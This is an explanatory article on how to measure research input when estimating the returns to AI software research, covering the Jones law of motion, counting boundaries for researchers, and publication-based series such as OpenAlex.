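# Measuring research input to AI software progress

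## What research input means and why its growth rate matters

AI software is everything in an AI system apart from the hardware: the design of the model, the training methods, the code, and the choice and preparation of data. People, and lately AI systems, improve it through research, and research input is the amount of that effort. Economists and AI forecasters measure research input to estimate how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill begin with an extreme case in which a million AI systems, each better than the best human AI researchers, all work on advancing AI. They argue that the data behind existing estimates are less reliable than most people realize.

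Software efficiency (A) is the capability that each unit of compute, or processing work, yields. It doubles when the same result needs half the compute. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about nine and a half doublings of software efficiency in seven years, or roughly a factor of 2.5 a year.

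Research input (I) has no obvious unit. An analyst can count papers, employees, dollars or hours of chip time, and these can grow at very different rates.

### The Jones law of motion

The usual link between research and progress comes from growth economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Later authors applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

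(1/A) (dA/dt) = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency at one moment, which is the change in A per unit of time divided by A. On the right, theta is a scaling constant whose value depends on the units of I.

Lambda measures how strongly the pace of progress at a given time responds to more research at the same time. If lambda is 1, doubling the research doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling the research raises the pace by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot split a problem into parts to work on in parallel.

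Beta measures how much harder further progress becomes as software efficiency (A) rises. With a beta of 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research produces. With a beta of 0, progress never gets harder, so a research staff of constant size produces a constant growth rate.

The long-run result depends on the returns to research, r = lambda/beta, which is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose research input has been growing steadily and then permanently doubles relative to its planned path. The growth rate of A at first jumps by a factor of 2^lambda. As A rises above its old path, the beta term slows its growth. Eventually A grows at its former rate again, but is 2^r times higher than it would otherwise have been.

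### Estimating r from two growth rates

Separate estimates of lambda and beta require long series in which research and efficiency do not simply rise together. For r alone, two growth rates are enough, provided that both quantities grow steadily. The derivation is short. If A grows at a constant rate, the left side of the law is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Its logarithm is log theta − beta log A + lambda log I. Differentiating with respect to time removes theta and leaves:

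lambda × g_I = beta × g_A, and therefore r = lambda/beta = g_A/g_I

Here g_A and g_I are the growth rates of software efficiency and research input, each given as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Doubling in a year corresponds to a growth rate of 0.69, and tripling to 1.10.

Erdil and colleagues recommend this ratio for rough estimates. For the United States economy from 1948 to 2014, they divide productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year by research input growth of 5.15 percent and get about 0.27. Each doubling of research input therefore came with roughly a quarter of a doubling of productivity. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same ratio for AI. They consider it a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they do not expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate their own development. The ratio can be badly wrong when growth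 is uneven. For the chess engine Stockfish, it gives 2.4, while a fuller statistical fit gives 0.83.

Suppose AI software efficiency triples every year, so that g_A is 1.10. If research input doubles every year, r is 1.10/0.69, or 1.58. If research input triples every year, r is 1. Progress is the same in both cases, but the second takes more research.

The numerator is also uncertain. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly efficiency growth. These were a factor of 3 for pretraining, the first and general stage of training, and factors of 3.5 and 10 for the whole stack, which also includes the later stages. The table gives r for each of these estimates at three rates of input growth.

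| Yearly growth of research input | Efficiency ×3 | Efficiency ×3.5 | Efficiency ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.58 | 1.81 | 3.32 |
| ×3 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.10 |
| ×4 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.66 |

Estimates vary even more widely than these figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. Unlike the other figures, this one measures how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen, with later training stages included.

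One number may also be inadequate to describe efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time and surveyed the literature for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small compute scales. Much of the rest appears only in large training runs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) infer that estimates of r from a period of fast compute growth may credit research with gains that depended on the extra compute, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

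### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

No measure of research input is complete. A count of authors omits engineers who never publish, and a count of company staff omits academics. How much this matters depends on whether the error changes over time.

Suppose a measure records a fixed fraction c of true research input, I. The recorded quantity is c × I, and its logarithm is log c + log I. Because log c is constant, it doesn't affect the growth rate or the estimate of r. In the law of motion, a different value of theta compensates for the error. If c changes over time, the recorded growth rate becomes g_I + g_c, where g_c is the growth rate of c, and the estimate of r is wrong.

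In a hypothetical case, true research input doubles every year, from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 in three years, while software efficiency triples every year.

| What the count includes | First count | Count three years later | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 8,000 | ×2.00 | 1.58 |
| Half, throughout | 500 | 4,000 | ×2.00 | 1.58 |
| Half at first, everyone at the end | 500 | 8,000 | ×2.52 | 1.19 |
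| Everyone at first, half at the end | 1,000 | 4,000 | ×1.59 | 2.38 |

A count that leaves out half the researchers throughout still gives the right estimate of r. The two counts whose coverage changes give estimates that differ by a factor of two, even though each is complete in one of the two years. The error is smaller over a longer period: if coverage rose from half to all of the researchers over ten years instead of three, the estimate of r would be 1.44.

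An input measure can leave out part of research input as long as that part grows as fast as the part it includes. Chan and colleagues apply this to research fields, where leaving out neighboring fields that also contribute to progress distorts r unless their labor grows at the same rate. Similarly, a change in patent law can raise or lower the number of filings while the amount of research stays the same, creating a false jump or drop in the series. Accumulated input also needs a starting value, and an error in that value does not cancel out.

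### Why forecasters watch for r = 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why r = 1 is the threshold for accelerating progress if AI systems take over all AI research. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and software efficiency, A, measures how much research labor those chips can produce. Doubling A then doubles the automated workforce, so research input, I, is proportional to A. Substituting this into the law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(lambda − beta). If r is above 1, lambda exceeds beta and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

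Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, taken from Ho and Whitfill. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The evidence is thin for so large a conclusion, because two of the three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1, with the lowest reaching 0.38. Epoch AI adds that thinking is the only input in this argument. If research also needs experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they require, the case for acceleration is weaker.

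Without full automation, r still matters, but only in combination with two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the elasticities that measure how much research effort responds to AI capability and how much capability responds to software efficiency. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration. With r set at 1, they find that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent for this to happen. They roughly estimate 9 percent for recent models and think that figure is probably too high.

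That value of r assumes that research input triples every year. If input only doubles, r is 1.58 and the requirement falls to just under 10 percent, close to their figure for recent models. The estimated distance from self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends heavily on how fast research input has been growing.

### Matching the input to the output

An input measure also has to cover the research that produced the measured improvement, and for some technologies nobody knows how to build one. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who studied research productivity across several industries in 2020. They left the price of light out of their study, although they had a good historical series for it. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and the economists could not construct a series that covered the research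 behind all of them.

In AI, the research counted as input should match the efficiency gain being measured. For pretraining efficiency, that means the research that improved pretraining, while a measure of the whole stack should also include work on the later stages. Research may also affect training efficiency differently from inference efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to run a finished model. Chan and colleagues note that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the number of AI researchers a company could run, yet existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency.

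The two growth rates must also cover the same years. The estimate of r = 1 by Cunningham and colleagues does not fully meet this requirement. Its numerator, the factor of 3, describes pretraining and rests on data from 2012 to 2023. Its denominator draws on total staff numbers at AI companies between 2022 and 2025 and on recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips. The estimate is useful as a rough starting point, but the two rates also describe different activities.

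Four kinds of quantity are candidates for the input:

- People are the most common choice. For several software fields, Erdil and colleagues counted the distinct authors of published papers.
- Pay gives another route to the quantity of labor. Bloom and his co-authors divided research spending by an estimate of researchers' wages. Pay can also serve to give more weight to more skilled staff.
- Experiment compute is the compute that goes into research runs, as opposed to the final training of a released model or serving users. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat it as an input separate from human thinking and estimate how easily one replaces the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.
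- AI systems at work are the newest candidate. They write experiment code and carry out other research tasks, and the compute that runs them can serve as a measure of how much they do.

Counts of human researchers have always left out the work of AI systems. This mattered little while that work was negligible, but the error grows as AI systems do more of the research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning AI systems writing code for the company, had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on such work.

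## Deciding whose work counts

An analyst must first decide whose work to include. The narrowest common choice is the research staff of frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the best current capability. A wider measure covers all AI companies, including smaller developers and firms that do AI research without training frontier models. The broadest adds the rest of the field, including academics and students. These groups have grown at different rates, so the choice can change r several-fold even if every head count is exact.

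### Why narrow measures grow faster

Someone studying progress in computer chess could count either the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone worldwide who researches game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues use this example to explain that in a new field the narrow count often grows far faster, because it starts from a lower base. A company with 500 researchers doubles its research staff by hiring 500 more. Those 500 hires make up one percent of a field of 50,000, and if they already worked in that field, its total does not change.

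Many company researchers came from universities or would once have stayed in them. Roughly 70 percent of AI PhDs take jobs in private industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier, according to an MIT Sloan article on research by Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed. The article also reports that industry hiring had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of research faculty had stayed about flat. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes the same shift in the United States, from universities to large incumbent firms. These moves add to research input only if researchers achieve more at companies than they would have at universities. That is plausible for someone who gains access to thousands of chips, but if she would have made the same discoveries at a university, a count that covers only companies overstates the growth in research input.

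Counting only work on a narrower topic can also make research input appear to grow faster. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, tracked papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The share of accepted papers on this topic at eight conferences rose from 2.07 percent in 2022 to 34.64 percent in 2024, so the share alone roughly quadrupled each year. Researchers who switched from other AI topics, or merely began to use the new keywords, add to the count for foundation models but not to a count of all AI research.

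### Spillovers against relevance

The main argument for a broad measure is that ideas cross from one field to another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which carry information past a layer of a neural network. These connections came from computer vision, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on them. A count of only language-processing papers therefore misses some of the research behind language models. Company work also builds on academic work. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) credits academic teams with the first advances in deep learning.

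The argument for a narrow measure is that most outside research has little to do with frontier systems. The accepted papers that Hao and colleagues examined used a median of four GPUs, and only 13.3 percent dealt with pretraining. Most of them therefore could not have contributed much to an efficiency gain measured in pretraining alone.

Methods from small experiments may also fail, or matter little, in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Two changes explained 88 percent of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, that the team could reconstruct at 2023 compute levels. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, and the other was a better division of compute between model size and training data. Both become more valuable with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times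 as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The 88 percent figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model the team trained for these comparisons had 29 million parameters.

However, an innovation that helps at large scale doesn't have to come from a large experiment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the original Transformer paper together took 4 × 10^19 operations. The models were trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. Small groups usually cannot confirm that a method still works at frontier scale. Barnett expects that this will often take much more compute than the first experiments. This makes frontier staff hard to replace, but it doesn't justify giving outsiders a weight of zero.

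Ho and Whitfill cautiously favor a broad count that includes academia. They expect labor and compute to have grown more slowly there than at AI companies, so including academia would lower the growth of research input and raise r. They do not calculate by how much. Adding every computer vision paper would include much unrelated work, and there are no good data on academic research compute. They also accept the counterargument that outside innovations may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they will work at frontier scale. They conclude only that the true r may be higher than the measured one.

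### Where adopted innovations came from

One way to judge how much outsiders matter is to trace the methods in finished models to their inventors. Barnett did this for 36 pretraining innovations in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By author affiliation, 29 came from industry and 7 from academia. The academic ones include AdamW, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one of the Transformer's central operations. The two innovations that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' estimate both came from industry.

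"Industry" covers more than the frontier companies, though. The 29 methods include some from firms in Canada and Singapore, which supports the middle option of counting all AI companies.

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists 26 innovations that developers had adopted in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google originated 14, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. Because the paper compares companies, it leaves out innovations with only academic authors, such as the widely used Adam optimizer, so its list can't be used to estimate academia's share.

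Both lists credit each innovation to the paper that introduced it and not to the earlier research behind that paper, which probably understates academia's share. Cottier and colleagues dropped weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's parameters small, because it could date back as far as a statistical technique called ridge regression. Developers also tend to cite their own organization's work. DeepSeek, for example, had made 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. Neither list covers secret methods in closed models, and adding them would lower academia's share.

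### Relevance weights

A relevance weight counts each outside researcher as a fraction of a company researcher, which is a compromise between leaving outsiders out and counting them equally. Suppose that over three years company research staff double annually, from 500 to 4,000, while the number of outside researchers grows by 20 percent a year, from 50,000 to 86,400. Suppose also that software efficiency triples every year.

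| Weight of each outside researcher | Input at start | Input three years later | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (companies only) | 500 | 4,000 | ×2.00 | 1.6 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 4,864 | ×1.69 | 2.1 |
| 10 percent | 5,500 | 12,640 | ×1.32 | 4.0 |
| 100 percent (everyone equally) | 50,500 | 90,400 | ×1.21 | 5.7 |

Outsiders are so numerous that even at a weight of 1 percent they supply half the input at the start and 18 percent by the end. As their share falls, growth in total input speeds up, from 60 percent in the first year to 79 percent in the third. The figure of 2.1 is an average for the period. If each group kept growing at the same rate as before, estimates from later years would approach 1.6 at any fixed weight.

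Barnett's counts of adopted innovations can be used to choose a weight. If 50,000 outsiders produced 7 adopted innovations while 500 company researchers produced 29, an outsider would get about 0.24 percent of the weight of a company researcher, and r would be 1.7. The same method works for papers. Hao and colleagues found 4,851 foundation-model papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry. Dividing Barnett's innovations by these totals gives an academic paper about 7 percent of the weight of an industry paper. This estimate is very rough because the innovations date from 2014 to 2024 but the papers only from 2022 to 2024, and because it counts a minor saving as equal to the Transformer.

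An analyst could also give more weight to academic papers whose text resembles that of company papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) matched academic papers on language processing with similar industry papers. However, two papers can be similar without either having influenced the other, and a large academic literature makes a close match more likely by chance.

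A fixed weight assumes that outside research stays equally useful, which may not be true. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) explains that companies have a commercial reason to limit what they disclose. Academics who cannot see current methods may spend more of their time on problems that companies have already solved. In the example, a constant weight of 2 percent gives an r of 2.5. If the weight falls from 2 to 1 percent over the three years, r is 2.8, which is higher than a constant weight of either 1 or 2 percent would give.

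### Borderline groups

Some groups are hard to place under any of the three boundaries. They count if their work raises software efficiency as the analyst has measured it.

**Infrastructure engineers** build the systems that spread training across thousands of chips. In Barnett's catalog, 16 of the 36 innovations concern distributed training or more efficient computation, and 13 perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently. Whether such innovations raise measured efficiency depends on the unit used to measure training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Using the chips better doesn't change that number, but it would reduce the dollar cost or the chip-hours. Engineers who run research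 clusters belong in the count with either kind of unit because they let researchers finish more experiments, but engineers who only keep a product running for users do not.

**Data and evaluation staff** belong in the count if they develop ways to select, clean or generate training data, or run tests that guide research decisions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from better data selection at no more than threefold, and consider that figure highly uncertain. People who label data in bulk are better counted separately, since a company can hire many more of them without adding any researchers.

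Product staff do not count as research input, but company staff totals usually include them. If total staff double every year while the research share falls from 60 to 40 percent over three years, an r of 1.6 calculated from total staff rises to 2.0 when only research staff are counted.

**Safety researchers** are harder to separate from the rest. They helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Cottier and colleagues include this method in their list of innovations, and it became a standard part of later-stage training. Safety researchers who work on training methods should count if the efficiency measure covers later stages, but those who study misuse or write release policies should not.

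**Chip designers** mostly improve hardware, which a measure of software efficiency is meant to exclude. A chip company's software and model teams are the exception. Mertens and colleagues include Nvidia among ten major model developers.

**Open-weight developers** publish their models' trained parameters for others to use. Those near the frontier clearly belong in the count, and Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek in their data. If the thousands of people who adapt published models were counted equally, they would far outnumber the few teams whose work others build on. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that a small number of base models shape most later development.

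### One company or a pool

Counting a single company's staff sets a clear boundary, but companies depend heavily on one another's research. The 14 Google innovations identified by Cottier and colleagues appear 55 times across the ten models, several of which came from other companies. A count of staff at a company that adopted these innovations would leave out the Google researchers who developed them.

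Pooling the companies includes this shared research, but it also counts secret work more than once when companies duplicate it. If two companies with 500 researchers each become four with 2,000 each over three years, while efficiency triples yearly, the pool grows from 1,000 to 8,000 researchers and r is 1.6. But if all the companies secretly make the same discoveries, the pool achieves no more than one of its members. Distinct research then grows only from 500 to 2,000 researchers, and r is 2.4. This error would not arise if the number of companies and the amount of duplication stayed constant.

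Lambda already accounts for some duplication. But adding rival companies probably causes more duplication than adding staff to one company, where colleagues can see each other's results. An r estimated from a pool that has gained companies may therefore be too low for a forecast about one company that automates its own research.

Real progress lies between full sharing and full duplication. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models and estimated that, between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5. Among major developers, the smallest model that could reach a low threshold on the test needed one-fiftieth as much compute by the end of the period. Shared and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to this gain.

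They also found that some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as small developers. This gap matters less for estimating r than its size suggests, because the statistical model treats each company's advantage as constant, which leaves growth rates unchanged. The gap can also reflect the use of larger "teacher" models to train smaller ones. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so a growth rate for one company can depend heavily on which of its models the analyst compares. Most published efficiency estimates draw on models from many developers, so a pool of developers matches them better than a single company does.

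### Choosing and stating a boundary

An analyst can choose a boundary in six steps:

1. Define the efficiency gain first: the training stages, the unit of compute, the companies and the years.
2. List the main innovations behind the gain and trace them to their authors, with a fixed rule for mixed teams. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, for example, uses the label "Industry - Academia Collaboration" when at least 30 percent of the authors come from each side.
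3. Include every group that produced a substantial part of the gain, and apply the same test to borderline staff in every year.
4. Decide how companies enter the pool. If a new company joins, add its earlier years as well, so that the total does not jump. Anthropic began in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, whose move should not look like a loss or gain of research.
5. Give outsiders a weight, explain where it comes from, and calculate r again with a weight of zero and with a much higher one.
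6. Estimate how much secret work the companies repeat, and whether that share has changed.

The resulting statement can be as short as this example: "Research input is the number of full-time staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who worked on pretraining, training data or research infrastructure between January 2023 and January 2026. Academics who wrote pretraining papers each count as 1 percent of a full-time staff member, with results also given for 0 and 10 percent. The count excludes product staff and chip designers and does not correct for duplicated work."

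## Counting papers, authors and occupations

After choosing a boundary, an analyst needs yearly figures for the research inside it. Companies rarely publish detailed staff numbers, but records of published papers are public and go back decades. Several estimates of r for AI software therefore use counts of papers or authors to measure research input.

### Building a series from OpenAlex

OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly work. Each record lists a work's authors, institutions, date and subject tags. OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)* describes an older set of about 65,000 tags, called concepts, arranged in six levels from broad to narrow. A machine-learning program assigned concepts to each work based on its title, abstract and other details, and gave each assigned concept a score.

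Erdil and colleagues used these concepts to count authors in four software fields. For computer vision, which develops software that interprets images, a count like theirs takes six steps:

1. Fix the years. The efficiency estimate for computer vision covers 2012 to 2022, so the count should too.
2. Choose the concept codes. Computer vision is C31972630 and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, is C108583219. OpenAlex warns users not to filter by name.
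3. Intersect the codes, keeping only works that carry both.
4. Remove anything that isn't a paper, since OpenAlex also lists books, datasets and theses as "works".
5. Count by publication year. For papers, this means adding up the records. For authors, it means collecting the author identifiers and counting each one once a year, however many papers that person wrote.
6. Calculate the yearly growth rate. If 1,000 authors become 8,000 in five years, it is ln(8)/5 = 0.42, or 52 percent a year.

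Requiring both codes excludes older vision methods and deep learning work on speech or text. It also raises the growth rate, because deep learning was still a small specialty in 2012. A vision researcher who took it up in 2015 counts as a new author, even if she had worked on vision for twenty years. Repeating the count with the computer vision code alone shows roughly how much of the growth comes from such switches.

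The minimum score an analyst requires for a tag also affects the count. Whenever the program assigned a narrow concept, OpenAlex also attached the broader ones above it, often with low scores. An analyst who accepts every tag will count many papers that have little to do with the subject.

These codes are now of little use for recent years. OpenAlex replaced concepts with topics in 2024 because concepts were hard to maintain and unevenly accurate. It no longer assigns concepts to new works, so a series built on the old codes will fall sharply in recent years even if research continues to grow. OpenAlex's *Deprecations* tells users to replace the old concept filters with topic filters. It also describes an optional expansion of the index, so two analysts can get different totals from the same search if only one includes the expansion.

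An analyst who switches from concept codes to topic codes should not join the two series directly. Suppose the concept codes give 10,000 papers for 2022 and the topic codes give 14,000. Joining the series in 2022 would add a false increase of 40 percent, or about 12 percent a year over a three-year period. The analyst should instead calculate growth up to 2022 from the concept codes and growth after 2022 from the topic codes, after checking that both series grow at similar rates in the years they share.

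### How authors and papers differ

Author counts and paper counts are related by a simple identity, because both sides of it count the names on papers:

papers × authors per paper = authors × papers per author

The growth rate of papers equals the growth rate of authors, plus that of papers per author, minus that of authors per paper. Suppose 10,000 authors each put their names on two papers a year, and every paper has four authors. The field then produces 5,000 papers a year. If teams grow to five people and everyone still puts their name on two papers, the count falls by a fifth, to 4,000, even though just as many people are doing research.

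Erdil and colleagues counted distinct authors. Ho and Whitfill counted papers, because some researchers are more productive and publish more. They describe this as the approach of earlier work, but it is a different measure from an author count. Neither count measures hours of work. An author count gives a student with one short paper the same weight as a full-time researcher with ten. A paper count corrects for that, but gives a minor paper the same weight as the one that introduced the Transformer.

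### Returns in four software fields

Erdil and colleagues combined their author counts with published estimates of efficiency growth in four fields: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be made true; and linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems with linear constraints.

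| Field and years | Efficiency doubles every | r from growth rates | Implied yearly growth in authors | Median r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 9% | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 8% | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

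The growth in authors is calculated from the two columns before it. In computer vision, a doubling every nine months is a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by 1.45 gives a continuous rate of 0.64 for authors, or growth of 89 percent a year.

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have by far the highest r, because r divides efficiency growth by growth in the number of authors. Efficiency grew 2.7 times as fast in computer vision, but the number of authors grew nearly eight times as fast. If the number of SAT authors had grown by 89 percent a year, as it did in computer vision, r for SAT solvers would be 0.54 instead of 4.17.

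Growth of 89 percent a year for a decade multiplies the number of authors by almost 600. Universities cannot train new researchers that quickly, so much of the increase must come from people who moved to deep learning from other methods, or who just started using the term. If half of the measured growth rate came from people who would have contributed just as much under their old label, r for computer vision would be 2.9.

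The efficiency figures also have weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers rather than measuring it directly. They combined a study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance. The figure for reinforcement learning describes sample efficiency, which is how much experience a system needs to learn a task, not how much compute it needs.

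The authors counted may also differ from the people responsible for the improvement. A single code covers linear programming, so the count probably includes many people who use linear programming to plan deliveries or schedule staff and have never tried to make a solver faster. The count cannot show whether the number of these users grows at the same rate as the number of people working on faster solvers.

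### Where the intervals come from

To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. They deliberately chose a wide starting range for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. They added random fluctuations to the Jones law of motion, then updated on one observation for each field, its total efficiency gain over the period. This narrowed the interval for computer vision to between 0.82 and 2.42.

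Lambda and beta cannot be estimated separately from one observation. The median for lambda is above 1 in all four fields and reaches 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than quadruples the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is still reasonably accurate. The data barely constrain lambda in computer vision, where the 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

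The intervals for r also leave out uncertainty about whether the author count is the correct measure of input, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they have too little data to compare alternatives. For SAT solvers, the interval lies entirely above 1, but a broader or narrower set of codes could shift the whole interval.

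### Language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to language models, counting papers tagged with both natural language processing (C204321447) and deep learning. Their central estimate of r is 1.9, which is higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and is the top of the range that Chan and colleagues quote. Of the three estimates, only this one has a 90 percent interval that lies above 1. If efficiency triples every year, an r of 1.9 corresponds to the number of papers growing by about 78 percent a year.

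The lowest of their three estimates, about 1.2, must belong to computer vision or reinforcement learning. Erdil and colleagues had found higher medians for both fields, 1.44 and 1.58, when they counted authors. The switch from authors to papers may explain some of the difference.

The language-model estimate is more uncertain than its interval suggests. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they assumed the rate was constant, though they consider the evidence for this quite weak. They also point out that much AI research consists of training models, which a paper count doesn't measure directly. If companies' unpublished work on language models grew faster than the published literature, the true r is below 1.9.

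### Counting people by occupation

Employment statistics include people who never publish. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measured labor as the number of people in occupations related to computer science. They combined this count with an estimate of total computing power available in the United States to explain AI progress over several decades.

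They treat everyone in these occupations as equally productive and assume that average quality stays constant. In support, they point out that wages in these occupations have kept a constant premium over general wages since 1970. If the average worker had become much more skilled than workers elsewhere, the premium should have risen.

A greater difficulty is that most people in computing do not work on AI, so the count gives the right growth rate only if AI's share of the workforce is constant. Douglas and Verstyuk make the same assumption about computing power and give evidence against it. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. AI's share of computing staff has probably risen too.

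Counting the whole computing workforce instead of only AI researchers can raise r about sixfold. Suppose the workforce grows by 3 percent a year, while the share who do AI research rises from 1 to 5 percent over ten years. The number of AI researchers then grows by 21 percent a year. If software efficiency triples every year, r is 5.8 when calculated from the number of AI researchers and 37 when calculated from the whole workforce. Occupational counts are more useful as a check on long-run trends than as a measure of recent AI research.

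### Counts of the whole field

The broadest publication counts cover all of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI publications is still growing. According to iAfrica, a news site that summarized the report, the number rose from roughly 102,000 to 258,000 over the decade studied. That is 9 or 10 percent a year, far below the 89 percent annual growth implied for the number of authors in deep learning for computer vision. AI publications now make up 40.9 percent of computer science publications.

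With efficiency tripling every year, input growth this slow would give an r of around 12. A figure that high reflects the breadth of the count more than the returns to research on language models.

Some of the fastest growth in AI-related publications is outside computer science. Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26 percent from 63,547 in 2024. A biologist who uses an existing model to propose drug molecules adds to this total without making AI software more efficient. Including these publications in research input would raise its growth rate and lower r.

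### How publication counts go wrong

Publication counts can grow faster or slower than research input for several reasons. In the following example, true research input grows by 50 percent a year for five years, while software efficiency triples each year. Each row changes one thing about the published record.

| Change over the five years | Yearly growth of the count | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | ×1.50 | 2.7 |
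| The published share of research falls from 80 to 40 percent | ×1.31 | 4.1 |
| The share of "AI" papers that do research on AI falls from 90 to 60 percent | ×1.63 | 2.3 |
| Co-authors who did no research come to add a quarter to the author count | ×1.57 | 2.4 |
| The index has only 80 percent of the final year's papers | ×1.43 | 3.0 |
| AI writing tools raise the number of papers per researcher by 30 percent | ×1.58 | 2.4 |
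| Each paper comes to require 50 percent more work | ×1.38 | 3.4 |

Secrecy is probably the most serious of these problems for frontier AI. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020, the two groups were about equal in size. These figures cover code, not papers, but companies have similar reasons to withhold both.

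Industry also produced 87 of those 95 models, and academia produced one. But among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined, more than three times as many had a senior author from academia as from industry. A paper count therefore mostly tracks academic research, while the most capable models come from companies. An analyst can look for growing secrecy by counting each company's papers in OpenAlex and comparing the count with the company's staff numbers. If a company's staff doubles but its paper count stays the same, it is probably publishing a smaller share of its research.

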